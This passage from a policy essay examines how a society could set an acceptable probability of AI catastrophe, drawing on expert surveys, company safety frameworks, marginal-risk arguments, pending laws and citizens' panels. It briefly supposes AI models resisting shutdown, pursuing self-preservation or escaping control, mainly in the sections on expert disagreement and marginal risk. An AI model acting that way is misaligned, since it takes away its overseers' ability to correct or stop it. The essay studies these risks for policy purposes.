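The defence gives less support to any particular limit. If the method can accommodate every set of values, it provides no basis for choosing among them, and for AI the calculated limit ranges from 10⁻²² a year to better than even odds of death, depending on the values chosen. Shrader-Frechette complains that practitioners claim more objectivity than they have. She names Chauncey Starr, who tried to infer society's tolerance from accident statistics, among those who called their own analyses objective and their critics' views subjective.

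Her remedy is to have groups with different ethical assumptions produce rival analyses of the same decision. She reports that people have done this in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Cambridge, Massachusetts. For a frontier AI model, one team might count only people now alive, another might include future generations, and a third might exclude any risk that the people exposed to it had not agreed to. All the teams would have to use the same estimates of the danger and the benefits. A legislature could then see how much of the disagreement came from ethics, and would have to vote on that part itself.

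## What developers and experts say about acceptable risk

Legislatures have to choose the values that go into a cost-benefit analysis. Without waiting for that choice, AI developers already have to decide whether to go ahead with each new model. Many of them, and many researchers outside the companies, have said publicly how dangerous they think AI is. Because they know the technology best, their statements and decisions might seem a natural source for a risk tolerance.

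### Estimates, declarations and decisions

In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported the view of a senior researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, identified him in its newsletter *AISN #81* as Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, and reported that his estimate covered the next decade. It is tempting to conclude that Hubinger, or his employer, finds a 10 percent chance of extinction acceptable. But that conclusion confuses three things people can do about a risk:

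- They can estimate it: "I think the chance is 10 percent."
- They can declare it acceptable: "A 10 percent chance is worth taking."
- They can decide to proceed, for example by training the next model.

People state a tolerance for risk only when they say how much risk is acceptable. An expert's estimate of the risk doesn't reveal her tolerance, just as a poll respondent's estimate doesn't reveal his. A decision to proceed shows only that a person preferred it to the alternatives she thought she had, and all of those may have seemed terrible to her.

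Experts and developers often estimate AI risk, and developers make decisions about it every few weeks, but they rarely give a number for the risk they consider acceptable. The figure of three in a million attributed to Arthur Compton is famous partly because so few people responsible for a dangerous project have named one.

### How large experts think the risk is

The most detailed recent estimates come from the study of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that the experts assessed 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which panel members typically answer, see a summary of the other answers and revise their own. The experts spread their probabilities over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. For 18 of the 24 risks, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10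 percent or more if organisations and governments carry on as they do now.

In this study, "catastrophic" outcomes include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion in damage, so the study's estimates can't be compared with Hubinger's estimate for the death of everyone. They are also averages, which a few very worried experts can raise a lot. If 90 experts out of 100 gave a 1 percent chance and the other ten gave 91 percent, the average would be 10 percent.

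The experts' separate estimates don't show how likely they thought it was that at least one of the risks would cause a catastrophe. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 percent. The experts may have thought the total was lower, because the risks overlap and one cyberattack could count under several headings.

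The panel also considered what would happen if governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective precautions. The experts thought these would reduce the harm, but all 24 risks stayed above 5 percent and five stayed above 10 percent, including dangerous capabilities and AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. This comparison is more useful for setting a limit than the headline figure, because a rule like ALARP depends on how much further affordable measures could reduce the risk.

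MIT adds that most established frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is surely right if the catastrophe means a million deaths. But these frameworks come from other industries and their limits mostly concern deaths, so it is less clear what they imply about a financial loss of $100 billion.

The best-known single number comes from an older survey, run in 2023 by the research organisation AI Impacts. It invited about 20,000 AI researchers, and 2,778 took part. Half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5 percent or more. Scientific American describes several objections. Some questions asked people to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part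 because the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. Thomas Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully. Critics also objected that AI Impacts had received money from backers of campaigns about existential risk.

Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers were concerned about existential risk. She is right, and the survey is decent evidence that worry was common among researchers in 2023, but it is poor evidence that the true probability was near 5 percent. The respondents also had not seen any of today's frontier models.

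### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from 99 percent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. Field surveyed 111 people who work on AI to find out why experts disagree, and found two broad outlooks. Some see AI as a tool that people can control, while others expect advanced AI to behave more like an agent with its own drives, including self-preservation.

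The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human-beating AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

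Most of this disagreement is about how AI will behave, and evidence could in principle settle it. Suppose an engineer who thinks of AI as a tool sees a model resist being switched off. Her estimate of the risk should rise, but her willingness to accept a given level of risk may not change. Two experts whose estimates differ a thousandfold could therefore have the same tolerance for risk, and the survey didn't measure tolerance.

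The least worried experts were also the least familiar with safety research. Of all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. That may help, but people rarely study ideas they find far-fetched, so the experts' scepticism could just as easily explain their unfamiliarity. The survey was also small. One in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of whom had been through the same fellowship.

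### "I think the risk is 10 percent, and I continue"

Suppose a company's leaders think the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if they keep building AI and 11 percent if they stop, because a less careful rival would take their place. Continuing is then the safer choice, as it would be if the figures were 50 and 51 percent. Their decision to continue shows that they think stopping is riskier, but not that they find either risk acceptable. They could consistently want governments to stop every company, including their own.

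Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a version of this competitive defence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Earlier that year, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described humanity's passage to powerful AI as inevitable (Amodei, 2026).

The defence depends on several claims, any of which could be false. One is that a rival is ready to build the same thing about as soon. If a company's departure would delay powerful AI by a year, then by staying it gives up a year in which others could work on safety, even if powerful AI is inevitable.

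The rival must also be less careful. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. The company's own presence must also not make the race worse. Amodei himself warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. If competition from his company had led rivals to cut corners, the risk without it might have been 8 percent instead of 11, and continuing would have made the world more dangerous. Nobody can observe the world in which the company never existed, and the people estimating the risk in that world have a large stake in the answer.

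Finally, the defence assumes that companies can't agree to slow down together, an assumption that has weakened. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call. If they meant it, they consider the present pace more dangerous than the one they would choose together. Their statements are better evidence of how much risk they would tolerate than their decisions to keep building are, but they still don't quantify it.

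Companies can also hold back on their own. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This makes it hard to argue that competition leaves a leading company no choice. But a company that pauses general release can still train models and use them internally, and some of the risk comes from those activities.

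Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how people build and govern the technology, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. This is true, and it is a good reason not to treat a 10 percent risk as unavoidable if we want AI's benefits. We still need a limit on the risk, just as we have speed limits even though drivers can reduce their risk by taking care.

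Even if all its claims are true, the competitive defence can justify only a single company's conduct, because it depends on the company being unable to control its rivals. A government can control all the companies within its borders, and several governments together could control most of the industry. Governments that allow a 10 percent risk can't excuse it by saying that somebody else would have imposed it anyway, unless developers beyond their reach would have done so.

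### What the company frameworks commit to

Developers' most formal statements about risk are their safety frameworks, which describe how they will test and control their most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one, and found that many frameworks don't explicitly connect a model's capabilities to real-world harm. The frameworks also differ in what a company promises to do when a model is too dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some include deleting the model, while others go no further than pausing development.

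Stelling and colleagues think a framework should define the maximum risk its company will accept. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) contains no such figure. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that small groups won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Two people could honestly reach opposite decisions under this standard if a model raised the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. One might call the increase significant because the chance doubled, while the other might not because it rose by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

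Anthropic now commits to less than it did in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, that version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own, because the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while careless ones carried on.

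Anthropic has replaced its old promise with regular reports that must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and one other officer make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all its main rivals can show strong protections. It would therefore accept less risk if its competitors did too. This policy is honest about how competition works, but it makes the risk to the public depend partly on the least careful company.

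The reports describe risk mostly in words. Headings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, call some expected harms "low" and one kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely". "Low" could mean one in ten, as in a low chance of rain, or about one in a million a year, the risk of death that British safety regulators call broadly acceptable. Readers who don't know which scale the company means can't tell whether they agree. Outside reviewers use the same kind of language. METR, an independent evaluator with access to confidential data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. Its agreement is valuable support for the estimate, but it doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk.

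METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model may cross this threshold while the risk remains low, because the test is roughly whether AI has doubled the pace of progress or could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Both statements can be true, but neither gives an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

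Other companies are no more specific. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the risk indicators in the frameworks it examined were mainly qualitative. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, quote the companies' frameworks as they stood in October 2025. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that this did "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". "Meaningfully" has the same problem as "significantly", because someone has to decide how large an increase counts. OpenAI would also have to admit the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote that some precautions lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

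### How small increases add up

OpenAI's clause uses marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. Williams and colleagues consider this approach generally sensible, because comparing two models is easier than estimating the absolute probability of an event that has never happened. Choosing the baseline is difficult. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a world with only older technology, such as that of 2023, from a world that already contains the most dangerous models available. The paper finds that developers do not consistently specify which one they mean. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes fixed historical standards and marginal assessments as two approaches that developers choose between.

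An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose every developer considers a model acceptable if it raises the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Developers then release ten models in succession, each adding exactly that much to the risk from the models before it.

| Model | Risk added to the existing level | Total added since the start | Compared with existing models | Compared with a fixed starting point |
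|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | passes | passes |
| 2nd | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | passes | fails |
| 5th | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | passes | fails |
| 10th | 0.1 points | 1.0 point | passes | fails |

By the tenth release, the total risk has risen by one percentage point, or a million expected deaths, without any developer breaking the rule. Half of the Australians in the SARA survey refused a risk of that size, yet the public would be exposed to it even though no one had proposed it.

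A developer whose model adds a whole point can also pass by releasing it in ten stages. *marginal risk is bs*, a blog post, makes this objection and adds that the increases come faster as the number of developers grows. Releasing a model in stages may still help developers find problems while they are small, and the total risk can fall if vaccines or computer security improve in the meantime. But a test that measures only the latest step can't detect a rise or a fall in the total. A regulator would have to estimate the total risk and set a limit on it. If that limit were 0.1 points, the first model in the example would already reach it.

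Comparing a model's risk with that of competitors' models is also problematic. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of 13 published frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to other companies' models, explicitly or implicitly. A company that wants to relax its safeguards on this basis has to know that a rival's model is equally capable and less well protected, and rivals keep much of that information secret. It also has to assume that would-be terrorists know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing by using both. This justification fails for accidents, such as harmful medical advice, because the harm grows with the number of people using poorly protected models. It also fails for loss of control. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping, adding a second with the same chance could roughly double the danger.

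A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* shows how little each developer may seem to contribute even when the total is appalling. Suppose each developer has an 80 percent chance of building a superintelligence, the first to do so settles humanity's fate, and any superintelligence has a 90 percent chance of being fatal. The chance of doom with *n* developers is then

0.9 × (1 − 0.2^*n*).

The risk is 86.4 percent with two developers and 89.3 percent with three. Each of the three can truthfully claim that its own withdrawal would lower the risk by less than three percentage points. Those three reductions add up to under nine points, so about 80 points of the risk are missing from the developers' assessments of their own marginal contributions.

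Courts have faced a similar problem with asbestos. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who gets cancer after working at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have fallen ill anyway. Some jurisdictions still hold every operator liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a death that all of them helped to cause. Aviation regulators are even less likely to accept such an argument from an airline that wants to relax its maintenance because a competitor's planes crash more often.

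### Who sets the limit in law

As of December 2026, no authority in Europe or the United States sets a limit on AI risk the way regulators do for aviation.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a tolerance. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Ziosi and colleagues explain that a developer that signs has to apply criteria for acceptable risk and include a safety margin, in case its tests missed something, the model improves later or the safeguards fail. It also has to give its reasons for going ahead. But the developer writes the criteria itself and may express its estimates in words such as "moderate". Williams and colleagues add that the Code doesn't make clear whether a developer may justify weaker safety measures by pointing to a competitor's. European officials can question a company's reasons,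 but they haven't set a limit on how much risk is acceptable.

GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as well as the EU's law. This is understandable, since legislators needed a starting point and the frameworks already existed. But a threshold that a company chose for its own purposes can then gain legal force without a public debate about the risk it allows.

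The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter says in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors can check whether a company follows its controls, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable once those controls are in place.

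Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
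| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Any of the three would move part of the decision from companies to officials who answer to elected politicians. But an official who can block a "dangerous" model needs to know how dangerous a model has to be to be blocked. If Congress doesn't define that, the regulator will set the tolerance case by case, and companies will learn what it is from the models the regulator turns down. Even then, the decision would be better authorised than it is now, because people could challenge it in court or vote against the politicians responsible.

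### What experts can add

Outsiders depend on developers for information about the risk. METR could review Anthropic's report properly only because the company shared confidential data with it, and Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information from the published review. A law could require companies to share such data, but knowing their models still wouldn't give companies the right to decide how much risk other people should bear.

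Developers' financial interests are a further reason for caution about their risk estimates, though they can bias those estimates in either direction. Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold in a prospectus written for potential investors, who stand to gain if the company keeps building. That is a reason to distrust low estimates. But high estimates can also be good for business, because they make a product seem powerful and may encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulatory capture. The company's policy excludes outside reviewers who have a financial interest in it, a sensible rule that should also apply to anyone choosing the limit.

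Insiders are more credible when they say a risk is too high and give something up because of it. CBS News reported that Hubinger gave his estimate after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. Someone who leaves a well-paid job isn't promoting the company's products, and has seen evidence that the public hasn't. The resignation doesn't show how much risk that person would accept, because they might have left over a risk of 1 percent or of 30 percent, but it gives a regulator good reason to ask them what level of risk made them leave.

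Regulators could also ask developers more precise questions. Before training a new model, each developer could state its estimate of the total risk with and without it, the level of risk at which it would stop, and the level at which it would stop if the law held its rivals to the same rule. Suppose a company said it would stop at one in a hundred while its rivals were free to continue, but at one in a million if they had to stop too. The regulator would then know that most of the company's apparent tolerance came from competition, which the regulator can change.

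## What panels of citizens can decide after deliberation

A deliberative panel gives a small group of citizens evidence and several days of discussion before they say how much risk they would accept. Pollsters can ask more people, but respondents answer in seconds and often have little feel for the numbers. Developers can tell a regulator how much risk they would take, but they can't speak for everyone else who is exposed to it. Members of a deliberative panel speak only for themselves, unlike members of the stakeholder panels that AI policy experts favour, who represent organisations.

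### How a panel works

These panels have several names, including citizens' jury, citizens' assembly and deliberative poll. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a paper on collective consent to the use of data, describes a large citizens' assembly as about 100 people who deliberate for about 20 days. Juries are usually smaller and shorter. Deliberative polls often involve hundreds of people and end with a questionnaire. They all follow much the same steps, each of which addresses a weakness of ordinary polls or open consultations.

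Organisers choose panel members by lot because an open consultation attracts the people who care most, and many online polls rely on people who have signed up to answer surveys. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one such lottery. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. 734 people answered a questionnaire, 177 of them said they could attend for four days, and a weighted lottery picked 40. The volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have a university education, and the weights corrected for that. But weighting can't fully correct for whatever made more than 6,800 people ignore the letter or decline.

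The members then receive balanced evidence, since many people who answer a poll have never considered the subject. In 2017 a South Korean panel on two unfinished nuclear reactors received a 70-page sourcebook. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of such exercises, the organising committee wrote the chapters on the procedure and the science, while supporters and opponents of the reactors wrote the chapters arguing each case.

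Unlike poll respondents, panel members can also question experts. They can ask what "catastrophe" means or who worked out the 5 percent figure in the question they are answering, and then ask the next expert why she disagrees.

In facilitated discussion, members have to defend their opinions to people unlike themselves, while a facilitator stops the most confident from doing all the talking. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, describes a 2024 assembly in which 447 members, seated at tables of ten, discussed AI-generated scam adverts. An idea went forward only if its author convinced the other nine at the table. That rule is good for finding measures that nearly everyone can support, but it would be a poor way to measure tolerance for risk because it would hide how far people disagree.

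Finally, the members vote or write a report. In a deliberative poll, they answer the same questions before and after deliberating, and researchers also survey a control group that doesn't deliberate. If opinion shifts equally in both groups, the cause is probably something in the news. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,545 people in four countries who had discussed AI chatbots with a control group of 1,108. A written report gives reasons, which poll percentages don't, but readers won't know how many members disagreed unless the organisers publish the votes.

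### What panels on AI have considered

One of the earliest attempts to consult the public about AI risk was a ranking exercise. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The group's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) explains that participants completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". On a website, they picked the statement they preferred from each pair or added their own.

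The winning statement was that people should fully understand AI systems, because relying too much on something they don't understand is a huge concern. The least popular was a call to get rid of regulations and let the technology "run wild". The results show which concerns people put first, but they don't set a limit on risk. Participants didn't hear evidence or discuss the statements with one another, apart from six who later joined a roundtable with OpenAI. The company had agreed to attend the roundtable and to consider and respond to the report, but it didn't have to change anything.

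Later exercises included real deliberation. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the guiding questions as how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They were open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before it becomes final. This is a kind of risk tolerance, but it is not quantified and mostly concerns risks to the user. In the announcement, executives at Cohere and Meta praised the forum but did not commit to changing any product.

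A month earlier, the same laboratory had convened 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to consider the proposals in a Colorado law. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* says the law covers algorithms that make decisions about matters such as jobs, health care and housing, but not generative AI. Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the governor had assembled a separate group of industry, civil rights and privacy experts that same October, and that they agreed unanimously, behind closed doors, on a plan to rewrite the law. That plan became the basis for a narrower bill, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

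The Swiss assembly had more freedom to choose its subjects. Its 40 members produced 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, and a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. In the survey beforehand, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members' opening statement calls for limits on AI's capacity to make decisions autonomously, but none of the 20 proposals limits the risk of catastrophe.

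Other panels have had narrower subjects. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that a jury of 24 people considered AI in Irish health care in late 2024 and asked for strong legislation. *Deliberating the Algorithmic Future* describes a Brussels jury that considered an imaginary AI system for rationing electricity during a shortage. In May 2026, California opened its consultation on AI to every resident instead of choosing participants by lot. The most popular themes, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), were holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. The state says the results will help guide policy.

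None of these exercises asked participants what probability of catastrophe they would accept, and apparently no other citizens' panel has been asked. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) asks what level of existential risk is acceptable in the pursuit of advanced AI, and suggests deliberative polls to help the public consider such questions. It also warns that people with many immediate worries tend to disengage from dangers that seem remote. A panel can help by paying people to spend several days on one subject.

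### How far one evening can move an audience

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 dealt more directly with catastrophe, though it wasn't a citizens' panel. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then discussed the argument with him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

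Before and after the event, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of the 89 who completed both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 left it unchanged. The median rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. Participants newer to the subject changed their estimates the most.

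| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These results can't show what the public would think after hearing the same arguments, because the audience chose to come. Before Soares had spoken, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys, and the least impressed may have been the least likely to fill in the second. There was no control group. Soares co-wrote the study of his own event, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree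 with him, even anonymously. Like most polls on AI risk, the survey also measured how high people thought the risk was, not how much risk they would accept.

Nine of the 15 near-newcomers raised their estimate after an hour and none lowered it, which is the most useful result for anyone designing a panel. Opinion moved the other way at the Swiss assembly, whose members spent four days at a university's AI centre, heard an introduction from one of the centre's professors, and on average became more favourable to AI. They rated the organisers as highly neutral, and two such different events don't establish a pattern. But each audience moved in the direction one might have guessed from the choice of speaker, so it would be wise to let people who disagree about AI choose equal numbers of the speakers.

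### Two panels that judged nuclear risks

Citizens' panels have already made decisions about other hazardous technologies. In 2016 the government of South Australia was considering a royal commission's recommendation to store other countries' high-level nuclear waste for money. A jury of 50 first chose which parts of the commission's report the public needed to discuss. A second jury of about 350 then considered under what circumstances, "if any", the state could pursue the plan. World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* reports that the second jury deliberated for six days and heard from more than 100 witnesses.

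Two-thirds of the South Australian jury rejected the plan to store nuclear waste "under any circumstances". The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016) lists their concerns as economics, trust, safety and a lack of consent, particularly from Aboriginal people. Of these, only safety is about the size of the risk. A lower estimate of the chance of a leak would not have satisfied a jury worried about trust, and a panel on AI might likewise refuse any limit that it didn't expect companies to obey.

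Jay Weatherill, the state's premier, first said the debate was not over. About a week later he announced a referendum, according to Echo Education's *Should South Australia become the site of an international nuclear waste storage* (2016). The opposition party had also turned against the plan. An article on the activist site linksunten quotes Weatherill calling it "dead" some months later. The jury's verdict was not legally binding, but it made the plan much harder to pursue.

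The South Korean panel had a stronger mandate. President Moon Jae-in had promised to stop work on two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were more than a quarter complete. His government suspended construction and set up a commission to run a panel. After a month of study and a final three-day session, 471 citizens voted, and 59.5 percent wanted construction to resume (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*). Moon accepted the result and asked supporters of his election pledge to do the same (World Nuclear News, *South Korean president accepts public decision*).

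Each panel decided against what the leader who convened it seemed to want, which is some evidence that the organisers had not fixed the outcome. The verdicts also show that lay people can reach a decision about a long-term technical risk. But each panel answered yes or no to a particular project rather than setting a limit that a regulator could apply to the next one.

### A panel that could produce a number

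Organisers could get a number for risk tolerance by asking a panel several times whether it would accept a delay in return for a stated reduction in risk. Respondents to Australia's SARA survey made one such choice, but without days of evidence and discussion.

Suppose a legislature convenes 100 people for eight days. They must advise whether companies may release the next generation of frontier models now or must wait two years while researchers improve the safeguards. "Catastrophe" means an event that kills 100 million people within ten years. The evidence would cover:

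- what the new models could do that present ones can't, with high and low estimates of the lives and income that a two-year wait would cost
- how the extra time would reduce the risk, in the words of researchers who expect it to help a lot and of others who expect it to help very little
- what foreign developers would probably do in the meantime
- what small probabilities mean, using familiar dangers with known frequencies

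The members vote privately on four cases, and in each case waiting halves the risk. They don't have to decide which researcher's estimate of the risk is right. The votes below are invented.

| Risk if released now | Risk after two years | Expected deaths avoided | Votes to wait | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 88 | 82–94 |
| 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 74 | 65–83 |
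| 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 60 | 50–70 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 38 | 28–48 |

A majority of the panel would wait two years to remove a risk of one in 10,000, but not to remove a risk of one in 100,000. The regulator should therefore hold a model back if two more years of work would reduce the risk by more than one in 10,000. The panel's answers don't support that delay if the reduction would be less than one in 100,000.

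The pattern of votes across the rows matters as much as the vote on any one row. As with SARA's question, equal support in every row would mean that members had ignored the probabilities. Half of the members should see the rows in the opposite order, in case the first risk people see affects how they judge the others. The ballot should also let members say that even the lower risk is too high, since a vote to wait doesn't show that a member accepts the risk that remains.

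The last column of the table allows for the luck of the draw. If a share *p* of the members supports an option and there are *n* members, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

When 60 of 100 panelists vote in favor, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 9.6 percentage points. If the whole country had deliberated in the same way, support would probably have been between 50 and 70 percent, so the vote is barely distinguishable from an even split. A larger panel would narrow that range.

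| Panel | Support | Margin of error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 members | 60% to wait | ±9.6 points | 50–70% |
| South Australia, 350 members | two-thirds against the waste plan | ±4.9 points | 62–72% |
| South Korea, 471 members | 59.5% for construction | ±4.4 points | 55–64% |
| 1,000 members | 60% to wait | ±3.0 points | 57–63% |

The real margins are wider, because the formula assumes a perfectly random sample. For 500 people it gives at most 4.4 points, but Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* reports margins of 6.0 and 6.3 points for two surveys of 500 Colorado adults, whose answers needed weighting. Discussion widens the margin further, since one persuasive member can sway a whole table. If 100 people sit at ten tables of ten and the correlation between the views of people at the same table is 0.1, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.1), from 9.6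 to about 13 points.

A legislature could allow for this by acting only on a two-thirds majority. Panels could plausibly reach one, since *From Clicks to Consensus* notes that such panels typically reach high rates of agreement, and DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* recommends that assemblies on AI look for common ground among a supermajority. A better safeguard would be to run five separate panels of 100 with different facilitators and speakers. If the majority changed sides between the same two rows in all five, the result would be hard to attribute to one charismatic expert or an unlucky draw of panel members.

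### Technical difficulty and control of the agenda

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are well suited to judging how much risk a society will bear. This is its reply to critics, who often say that AI is too technical for citizens' panels. The post considers assemblies badly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which requires speed and specialist knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. Officials would have to act quickly in an emergency, but an assembly could limit their powers beforehand and review their conduct afterwards.

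This is a good answer about the tolerance, but it is difficult to apply. Experts' estimates of AI risk can differ a thousandfold, and a regulator has to know which row of the table describes the real world. The legislature would therefore have to decide in advance who, other than the developer, estimates the risk and how much to add for uncertainty.

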